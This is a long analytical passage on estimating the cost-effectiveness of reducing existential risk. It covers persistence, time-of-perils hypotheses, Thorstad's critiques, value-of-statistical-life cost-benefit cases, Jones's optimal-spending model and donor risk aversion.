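The next table covers a much weaker program, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. Muñoz Morán calls this a basis point, but it's a relative reduction. At a risk of 0.22% a year, the total absolute reduction is about a hundredth of a basis point. The values are in years of the present world, each worth about 8 billion people times 0.85 years of healthy life. "Logistic" value grows quickly and then levels off at a cap.

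| Risk over time | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two periods of peril | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponentially falling | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest value is about 110 million times the smallest. In a time-of-perils scenario, replacing constant value with cubic growth multiplies the result by about 6 million. (The text of Muñoz Morán's report gives 11 million, which doesn't match its table.) The smallest value is still equivalent to about 3.4 million years of healthy life.

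If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving each dangerous period, which Muñoz Morán calls a "great filter", a second one lowers the value of preventing extinction by only about a fifth. Ten more would cut the value of the future beyond them to about a ninth. That is a serious loss, but a high risk that never ends would reduce the value much more.

Persistence matters most over the first few decades. Assuming constant value and a time of perils, the program is worth 0.0018 years if it lasts one year, 0.088 if it lasts 50 and 0.21 if it lasts 500. The value rises almost in proportion to the program's duration up to 50 years, then flattens because little risk is left to remove once the dangerous century ends.

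Muñoz Morán doubts that large reductions in existential risk often last more than 50 years. Laws get repealed, technology changes, and other people may solve the same problem later.

In all 20 scenarios the future has a finite value, because the risk never falls to zero. The results depend heavily on how low it falls. Muñoz Morán's example uses 0.01% a year after the time of perils, which he picked "for no particular reason". At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about 10<sup>−43</sup>, and it's hard to see how anyone could be so confident that it won't survive that long. If the risk were ten times lower, the time-of-perils figure would be about ten times higher with constant value and roughly 10,000 times higher with cubic growth.

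The spread also makes averaging difficult. Suppose a donor assigns a 1% probability to a time of perils with cubic growth and 99% to constant risk and constant value. The program's expected value is then about 546 years, over a million times what it would be if the donor ruled out the time of perils. The average is therefore a poor guide to the scenario the donor considers most likely. Whether a donor should accept such an average depends on how much weight extreme outcomes deserve.

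### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. He argues that they confuse cumulative risk with the risk in one period, ignore background risk, and neglect how populations change. *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

**Cumulative risk.** Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point assumes that a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. Thorstad points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. To have a one-in-100-million chance of that, it would need an average risk of less than two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century. A tiny change in cumulative risk requires an enormous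 change in the risk per century, as with SoGive's 800,000-year future, and present generations have little control over the risk in the distant future.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that a program needn't control the distant future. If later centuries will be safe anyway, removing a millionth of a percentage point from this century's risk raises the chance that humanity survives the whole billion years by almost as much, and Bostrom's calculation is correct. But if later centuries are as dangerous as this one, humanity will almost certainly not survive that long, and the program is worth a very small fraction of what Bostrom claims. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether this century is part of a "time of perils" after which the risk will fall.

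**Background risk.** Humanity can survive an engineered pandemic and die out from something else. Thorstad adds this possibility to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate. Let $b$ be the biological risk per century and $r$ the total risk, with 10 billion people alive in each century. If $250 billion cuts the biological risk by 1% in every century, the gain in life-years is

$$10^{12}\times\frac{0.01\,b}{r(r-0.01\,b)}$$

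With a biological risk of 2% and a total risk of 20%, this is about 5 billion life-years, and each costs $50 instead of 12.5 cents. If the program cuts the biological risk only in this century, the gain falls to $10^{12}\times0.01b/r$, or a billion life-years at $250 each. The second calculation is fairer because the $250 billion pays for only one century of better health systems. At $250 per life-year, the program is 2,000 times less cost-effective than originally estimated, and worse than the $100 benchmark.

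This result also depends on later risk. If the total risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the expected future over the next million years is about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> life-years, and the cost drops back to about 20 cents. The constant 20% risk is an assumption, just like the million safe years it replaces. By Thorstad's own figures, a constant total risk of 1% is low enough for many of his revised estimates to beat the benchmark if the program works in every century.

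**Population dynamics.** Estimates of the number of future people usually start from how many the Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers instead ask how many children people will have. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe kills humanity. At 1.8 births per woman, the total is still only about 30 billion. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point would then protect 2 to 3 million future lives in expectation, about three times the 820,000 present lives it saves.

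One objection is that groups with high fertility will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy the size of their parents' families. Another is that technology will make raising children easier. He replies that washing machines and disposable diapers already have, and fertility kept falling.

These answers make a quick recovery less likely, but they can't rule out a recovery over thousands of years. Suppose there's a 1% chance that the population stays near 10 billion for a million years, giving about 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. That alone adds 10<sup>12</sup> lives to the average, over 30 times the 30 billion in the projection. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply that rejects his conclusion, mentions an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> possible future lives,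 and a far smaller chance of that many would still outweigh the projection. Thorstad allows that digital minds, if possible, might expand much closer to the physical limits than humans would.

The second and third corrections overlap. At a constant 20% risk, a stable population of 10 billion has only about 40 billion expected future lives, not many more than in the declining-population projection. An estimator who has already included a high background risk shouldn't also apply the full population correction.

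### Whether the danger will pass

The long-run value of preventing extinction depends heavily on the time of perils hypothesis, so the arguments for it deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilizations acquire dangerous technology before the wisdom to control it, and that those that gain it in time become safe. Ord adds that humanity as a whole could develop virtues such as patience and unity.

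In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither of them explains how this would make the risk fall quickly and very far. If the world united under a single government, for example, that government would answer to 20 times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, and would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. If the risk fell in the same proportion, it would go from 20% to 1%. In the earlier table, the program is never worth more than two centuries when the risk afterward is 1%.

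A more detailed argument comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from extinction, so a sensible society shifts workers and research into safety. In the model, the risk at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t=\delta\,C_t^{\epsilon}H_t^{-\beta}$$

where $C_t$ is the output of consumer goods, $H_t$ is the output of safety, and $\delta$, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are constants. For a range of these constants, the risk rises for a while and then falls toward zero.

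Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two doubts. First, the risks that worry pessimists most, from AI and bioweapons, come from technology rather than consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid from Earth could also steer one toward it. Second, the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country would rather leave the spending to others. People who want to fund existential risk reduction because governments neglect it will find the second doubt hard to answer.

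Settling other planets would help mainly against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen that travelers carry. Settlements light-years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia, and a time of perils that long adds very little to the value of work done today.

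That leaves advanced AI, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote and sets aside because he can't cover it adequately in one paper. If AI is a step risk, as McAleese treats it, a superintelligence that turns out well could end the danger, for instance by detecting engineered pathogens early and stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival. If the step comes within decades, the dangerous period is also short, so both conditions for the large multiplier hold.

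There are good reasons to doubt this too. If many companies and governments build powerful systems, each new generation could be another chance for disaster. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. At a risk of 0.01% per century, the arrangement would last a million years on average, but no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years. A superintelligence might be much more stable than any government, but nobody has tested this.

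Still, the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose safe AI would cut the risk from 20% this century to one in a million per century afterward. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 20,000 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under constant risk. Even if the chance of such a transition is only five in a million, it contributes as much expected value as the constant-risk case. Bringing the expected value down to $fv$ would require showing that the hypothesis is almost certainly false, which Thorstad's objections don't do. A donor who accepts this can still refuse to base the decision on such a small probability, but the disagreement is then about how to handle uncertainty rather than what the future will be like.

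None of this by itself favors AI safety over biosecurity. If AI ends the time of perils, preventing extinction by pandemic also gives humanity the chance to reach that safe future. If there is a 10% chance that AI later destroys humanity, preventing the pandemic is worth about 10% less than preventing the AI catastrophe. AI safety has a larger advantage only if the work also makes the world after the transition safer or better.

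### Effects that wash out

A program can prevent a catastrophe and still make no difference in the distant future. In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this with "nullifying events", which erase the program's effect. One example is a later extinction. Another is an event that would have led to the same outcome without the program, such as a new civilization arising after humanity went extinct. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate $r$, the chance that the effect lasts at least $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

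Thorstad gives a simplified version in which every nullifying event is an extinction. It compares two ways of spending $1 million. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, and the other slightly raises the chance $p$ that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, humanity settles the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each settled star is worth 5% as much as the Earth. The second option is worth

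$$p\int_0^{t_f}\left(v_e+v_s\,n(st)\right)e^{-rt}\,dt$$

where $v_e$ is the value of the Earth, $v_s$ is the value of a settled star, $s$ is the speed of settlement, $n(st)$ is the number of stars within the distance reached, and $t_f$ is when the universe becomes uninhabitable. Tarsney finds that this option is better if $r$ is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. At that rate, effects last an average of about 7,400 years.

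Thorstad then assumes that colonists need a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star, five light-years away, which makes the expansion 20 times slower. The risk must then be below about 0.15% per century for the chance of survival to be worth more than the certain benefit. At Tarsney's original threshold, the certain benefit is now 500 times better.

A donor whose best guess for the yearly rate $r$ is somewhat above one of these thresholds may still prefer the long-term program, because the rate could be much lower. Since the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, their total value is roughly proportional to $1/r^4$. If there's a 1% chance that $r$ is ten times lower than the donor's best guess, that possibility contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 times as much expected value as the best guess does. This conclusion depends heavily on space settlement. If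 value stays constant over time, the total is proportional to $1/r$, and the 1% chance contributes only a tenth as much as the best guess.

David Bernard, who worked with Muñoz Morán at Rethink Priorities, makes a different kind of reduction. Tarsney's rate describes how quickly effects disappear. Bernard's discount reflects how little we know about them. He treats an estimate of a future effect as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior, which is what we would have expected before seeing the estimate. If the prior is centered on zero with variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate for year $t$ has error variance $\sigma_t^2$, the adjusted estimate is

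$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_t^2}\times\text{original estimate}$$

Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look, so $\sigma_t^2$ grows and the estimate shrinks toward zero. For example, if the error variance grows in proportion to time and an estimate for ten years ahead is halved, an estimate for a century ahead is divided by 11, and one for 10,000 years ahead by about 1,000.

On these numbers, the Bayesian discount reduces the effect more than Tarsney's does for roughly the first 65,000 years, but much less in the very long run. At Tarsney's threshold rate, about a quarter of the effect remains after 10,000 years but only about a millionth after 100,000, when the illustrative Bayesian discount still leaves one part in 10,000. If value grows with the cube of time, a discount factor that falls only in inverse proportion to time can't offset that growth. A faster increase in forecast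 error would change this, but we can't infer from effects measured over a few decades how fast errors grow over millennia.

The discount may also be unsuitable for extinction. Forecasting an education program's effect on incomes in 50 years is a separate and harder task than forecasting its effect in five. With a program to prevent extinction, most of the uncertainty is about whether it succeeds. If it does, there will be people alive a century later because of it, unless something else would have saved humanity anyway or destroys it in the meantime. An estimator who has already included those possibilities through Tarsney's rate should apply Bernard's discount only to the remaining uncertainty, such as how many people there will be and how well they will live.

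## Estimates that count only people alive now or soon

An estimator can avoid most of the dispute about the far future by counting only people alive today and their near descendants. If preventing a catastrophe is worth the money for their sake alone, it matters much less how long humanity will last. Governments have a practical reason to count this way, since most voters care only somewhat about whether distant generations exist.

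### The value of a statistical life

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The *value of a statistical life* is the sum a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, which is different from what any one of them would pay to avoid certain death.

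Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to lower their risk of death, or by inferring it from what they do, such as buying smoke alarms or demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The method works best for small risks. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. People can't pay more than they have, so an estimator also has to model what they would give up to remove a large risk.

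### A cost-benefit case for the United States

The best-known application to catastrophes is Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that the United States should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't count. They define a global catastrophe more strictly than most writers do, as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

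They take their risk estimates for the next century from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill 5 billion people. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. After allowing for deaths from other causes, they estimate that the average American has a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

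Shulman and Thornley then price a program to reduce the risk:

| Part of the program | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Biosecurity plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to look for new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
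| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the cost up to $400 billion and assume that the program lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this to $646 billion, using a rate of 7% a year for ten years, as though the government paid everything at the start and got the whole benefit at the end.

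The 7% discount rate and the $7 million value are each the most cautious figure in official use. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions, with the cost held at $400 billion.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1-point reduction, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
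| The same as the first row, but $100,000 per year of healthy life instead of $7 million per life | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| 0.5-point reduction, $7 million per life, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life, 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate of the reduction. Under the cautious assumptions, the program only just passes when they value years of healthy life instead of lives, and it would fail if they valued each year at $50,000, a threshold American health researchers often cite.

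These benefits exclude everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley note that a coalition of countries could justify spending much more than one country could. On the cautious assumptions, a program that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

They also think this is the right argument to make to a government. Giving full weight to all future generations could justify extreme sacrifices now for a tiny reduction in existential risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. For this reason, they object to Matheny's comparison of a cost per life-year that counts future generations with the thresholds governments set for ordinary health spending. In their view, policy based on standard cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk almost as much as policy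 that puts future generations first. It would mainly miss projects like refuges for rebuilding civilization, which do little for people alive today.

### Testing the assumed reduction

The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that represents our uncertainty about this one. They claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence that it is true.

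On the cautious assumptions, the program breaks even if it lowers the 1.85% risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 3% of the total. That sounds easy for $400 billion, and it works out to only 0.016 basis points of risk reduction per $1 billion, far below the 0.1 to 10 that surveyed researchers give for effective projects.

But about 94% of the itemized cost is for biosecurity, which can do little about AI or nuclear war. The biosecurity measures cost about $300 billion, so they need to reduce existential risk by about 0.046 percentage points to justify their cost. On Ord's estimate of 3% per century, the risk from engineered pandemics is about 0.3% per decade, so the measures would have to remove about 15% of it. At the rate Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for better health systems, a 1% reduction for $250 billion, they would fall far short of that.

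One reply is that Ord's 3% covers only existential catastrophes, and pandemics that kill 5 billion people without ending civilization are presumably more likely and easier to stop. The other reply, which I find more convincing, is that preventing less extreme pandemics could alone justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, the risk is 1% a year, and spending $30 billion a year on biosecurity pays for itself if it cuts that risk by about a fifth. The World Bank thought better health systems could prevent at least that share of pandemics.

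The AI measures don't need to reduce risk by nearly as much, because they cost only $10 billion. Removing about 0.0015 percentage points, or roughly 0.15% of the AI risk for the decade, would justify that spending. A government would do better to judge each part of the program separately, since the ratio for the whole program doesn't show these differences.

Passing a government's test is also much easier than beating the best charities. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 points. Newberry estimated that the most effective traditional charities save a life for about $3,500. So the program could be an excellent use of American taxes even if donors could save more lives per dollar through those charities.

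### Duffy's common-sense case

Laura Duffy applied the charity test in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. Her "common-sense case" assumes that population and quality of life stay near their present levels or rise slightly. It counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally and nobody after that. Duffy, who was in her early twenties, chose this range because she guessed that her grandchildren would die in about 120 years and her great-great-grandchildren in about 180.

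She compares risk reduction with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets and, by her estimate, averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. Because all these estimates are rough, she treats two options as competitive unless one is at least ten times as good as the other. At her threshold of about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, existential-risk spending becomes ten times as good as bed nets.

A simple calculation gives roughly the same threshold. Eight billion people over 150 years, the middle of her range, make 1.2 trillion life-years, and one basis point of that is 120 million. A project that removes one basis point of risk per $1 billion therefore saves about 120 life-years per $1,000. Saving ten times as many life-years as bed nets, or 191 per $1,000, requires removing about 1.6 basis points per $1 billion (191 ÷ 120), and matching bed nets requires about 0.16.

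Duffy modelled twelve versions of a $100 million project. These are the nine she considers at least possible:

| Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
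| 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |

The projects that reach the threshold either have a 90% chance of affecting the risk or remove at least 50 basis points per $1 billion when they succeed. Duffy concedes that the chances of having an effect that she assumes are high for $100 million. With a 20% chance of any effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good, a success would have to remove more than 20 basis points per $1 billion to reach the threshold, which is over twice the top of the surveyed range.

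The threshold also depends on the time horizon. If one counts only people now alive and uses the earlier figure of 32.5 remaining years on average, it rises to about 7 basis points per $1 billion. The simple calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would happen immediately, so all 150 years would be lost. If it would happen halfway through the period, preventing it saves half as many life-years and the threshold doubles.

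### Counting animals

Duffy also modelled campaigns to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which are more cost-effective than bed nets if animals matter. To compare hens with people, she used *welfare ranges*, which measure how good or bad an animal's experiences can be relative to a human's. With values based on Rethink Priorities' research, averaging 0.29 for hens if they are sentient, the campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000, about 59 times as many as bed nets. To match the campaigns, a project to reduce existential risk would need to remove about 9 basis points of risk per $1 billion, which is close to the top of the surveyed range.

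If the welfare ranges for hens are much lower, at 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns avert only 73 DALYs per $1,000, and matching them takes about 0.6 basis points. The figures for shrimp vary even more. The estimate for a hypothetical program to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms falls from 1,471 DALYs per $1,000 to 18.5, or from far better than bed nets to slightly worse.

The comparison isn't even-handed, because Duffy counts animals when she values the campaigns but not when she values human survival. People who survive will go on farming animals. One reader estimated that the suffering of farmed animals worldwide is 4.64 times the happiness of all humans. If that's right and farming doesn't change, preventing extinction would do more harm than good over the period Duffy considers. One can reject the estimate, but someone who relies on high welfare ranges to favor the hen campaigns should also use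 them when valuing human survival.

### Jones's equation for optimal spending

Shulman and Thornley test one program at a fixed cost. Jones asks how much a society should spend in total to reduce the existential risk from AI. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety before a one-time risk of extinction. More spending means less consumption now but a better chance of living out the rest of life. The best amount is where the enjoyment lost from the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival:

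$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times\tilde V$$

Here $s$ is the share of income spent on safety and $\delta$ is the risk. The *elasticity* $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. $\tilde V$ is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for $\eta$ and uses a 1% risk. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

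His fuller model lets the effect of money weaken as spending grows:

$$\delta(x)=(1-\phi)\,\delta_0+\phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\phi$ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, $x$ is spending per person, and $\alpha$ is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The danger comes after ten years. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

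| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

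The best share to spend is lower when the money's effectiveness is 80% than at the baseline of 50%, because less money is then enough to remove most of the removable risk. The best share is zero if the money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones also drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33% of runs and at least 1% in 65%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1%, which is over $310 billion a year for the United States.

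These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. He values eliminating all of the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years totals 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be a mismatch in units. The equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption.

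If one subtracts all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the random runs would probably also give zero. With the same correction, the best amount rises to about 8% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and to 15.8% if the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates for AI. The result of the rough calculation falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. That is still about 30 times what the main AI safety donors together expect to give in 2026.

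Spending more can also be justified at a 1% risk if money reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes. In his baseline, removing even the first basis point of risk costs about $900 billion. At $10 million per life, removing a basis point is worth roughly $330 billion to Americans. Surveyed researchers think that effective projects can do it for $10 billion or less. If they are right about even the first few basis points, the United States should pay to remove those, whatever the best level of total spending is.

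### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Jones assumes that advanced AI will arrive whatever happens. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether a society should build it. They imagine a planner who acts for everyone and compares two futures. Without the new AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is a chance $p$ that everyone dies at the start. If $W_0$ is the value of the first future and $W_A$ is the value of the second without the risk, the planner is indifferent when

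$$p=1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

With future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner builds the AI only if $p$ is below 0.28%. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even explosive growth can increase it only by a limited amount.

The 0.28% figure is very sensitive to risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At 1 the limit is 45%, and at 2 it is only about 0.001%.

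The limit also depends on the starting level of consumption. The published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. They therefore already have more than 99% of the greatest possible wellbeing, and the AI could add almost nothing. If they consumed only 100 times the break-even amount, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%.

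Growiec and Prettner then ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI development. They set risk aversion to 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, the figure is 25%. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because with 30% annual growth, consumption would only be about one year behind where it would otherwise have been.

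They also suggest that ordinary risk preferences may understate the value of preventing extinction. People may accept some risk to their own lives partly because their children and others will carry on, which extinction would prevent. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about individual deaths, so it may miss some of what people would pay to keep humanity going.

### Why willingness to pay is not yet cost-effectiveness

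Willingness to pay is the most that a population should give for a stated reduction in risk, but it doesn't show whether anyone can deliver the reduction at that price. If Americans should pay up to $330 billion to reduce the risk by one basis point, a program that does so for $1 billion is a bargain, and one that needs $1 trillion is a waste.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their figures that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. That follows only if more investment would lower the risk, and their model does not include any effect of spending on risk. Jones's model does, but he had so little evidence about the size of the effect that in his simulations, spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk.

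Gan models that link for one kind of spending. In his simulated takeoff, the company's extra safety work reduces the services its customers receive over 18 months by 11.5%, or about two months' worth. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, the reduction described earlier. Together these figures give a ratio of effect to cost, though it depends on assumptions about how fast safety research makes progress.

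A donor also needs to know how much difference their own money makes. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) distinguishes the chance of an AI catastrophe from the chance that one person's efforts make the difference. The first can be 10% while the second is one in a billion. A government that funds a whole program can mostly ignore the distinction, but for someone giving $10,000, the second probability matters more.

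## Chance of no effect, chance of harm and attitudes to risk

Two grants can have the same expected value and still be very different bets. Suppose a donor is considering a $100 million grant with a 97% chance of doing nothing, a 2% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 10 basis points, and a 1% chance of raising it by 10 basis points. The grant is invented, but its odds are close to Rethink Priorities' 2023 defaults for a very large AI project. Its expected effect is

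$$0.02\times10-0.01\times10=0.1\text{ basis points}$$

or 1 basis point per $1 billion, which is within the range that surveyed researchers give. Counting only people now alive, the grant saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each. The next table changes only the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Expected reduction in risk | Present lives saved in expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.15 basis points | 123,000 |
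| 1% | 0.1 | 82,000 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | −0.1 | −82,000 |

Raising the estimated chance of harm by one percentage point reduces the grant's expected value to zero, and raising it by two makes the expected loss as large as the original expected gain. Nobody can estimate the chance of harm that precisely. Even with a perfect record of what 100 such grants had done, a funder would expect one to have backfired if the true chance was 1% and two if it was 2%, and luck alone often changes the count by more than one.

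The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If a backfire raised the risk by 20 basis points, the grant's expected value would be zero even with a 1% chance of harm. If backfires are only 30% as large as successes, as in the 2023 defaults, the expected value stays positive until the chance of harm reaches 6.7%. For AI grants, there is little evidence on either the size or the probability of harm.

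### Three kinds of risk aversion

A donor who accepts the 1% figure might still turn the grant down because it will almost certainly do nothing. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the donor wants to avoid. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy distinguishes aversion to the worst states of the world, aversion to making no difference or doing harm, and aversion to acting on probabilities that nobody knows.

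**Avoiding the worst.** Duffy models this attitude with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the possible outcomes from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, and scores an option as

$$x_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(x_i-x_{i-1})$$

where $P_i$ is the chance of getting at least $x_i$. If $r(P)=P$, this is the ordinary expected value. If $r(P)=P^2$, improvements that are less than certain count for less, so the bad outcomes have more influence on the score.

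Suppose extinction is worth 0, survival is worth 1, and the baseline risk is 10%. Without the grant, the score is 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 0.81. The grant raises the chance of survival to 0.90001, which raises the score by 0.000018 and the expected value by 0.00001. This attitude therefore makes the grant 1.8 times as valuable relative to a benefit that people receive whether or not humanity later dies out. It doesn't change whether the grant is good or bad, because the donor cares only about the overall chance of survival. With a 3% chance of harm, the grant would be 1.8 times as bad.

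The same attitude to risk can also make the grant less valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity survives and has a future worth 1,000 times as much as the ordinary one. Most of the grant's expected value then comes from that small chance. A donor who squares probabilities gives it a weight of only 1 in 10,000, so the grant is worth a sixth of what it is worth to a risk-neutral donor.

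Duffy's results are also mixed. In the common-sense case she wrote for Rethink Priorities, she says this attitude makes existential-risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes. But in her table, it lowers a project that removes 1.6 basis points of risk per $1 billion from ten times as good as bed nets to about 1.3 times. This may be because her model of bad states includes immense suffering among hens and shrimp, so extinction isn't the only outcome to avoid.

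**Making a difference.** A donor with the second attitude ranks the changes that the grant causes, not the states of the world that result. For the invented grant, these are −10 basis points, 0 and +10. With $r(P)=P^2$, the score is

$$-10+0.99^2\times10+0.02^2\times10\approx-0.2$$

so the donor should refuse. A much weaker aversion is enough. With $r(P)=P^{1.15}$, the score is already slightly negative. A donor with that attitude would give up a certainty of saving 10 people for a 1.8% chance of saving 1,000, where a risk-neutral donor would need only 1%.

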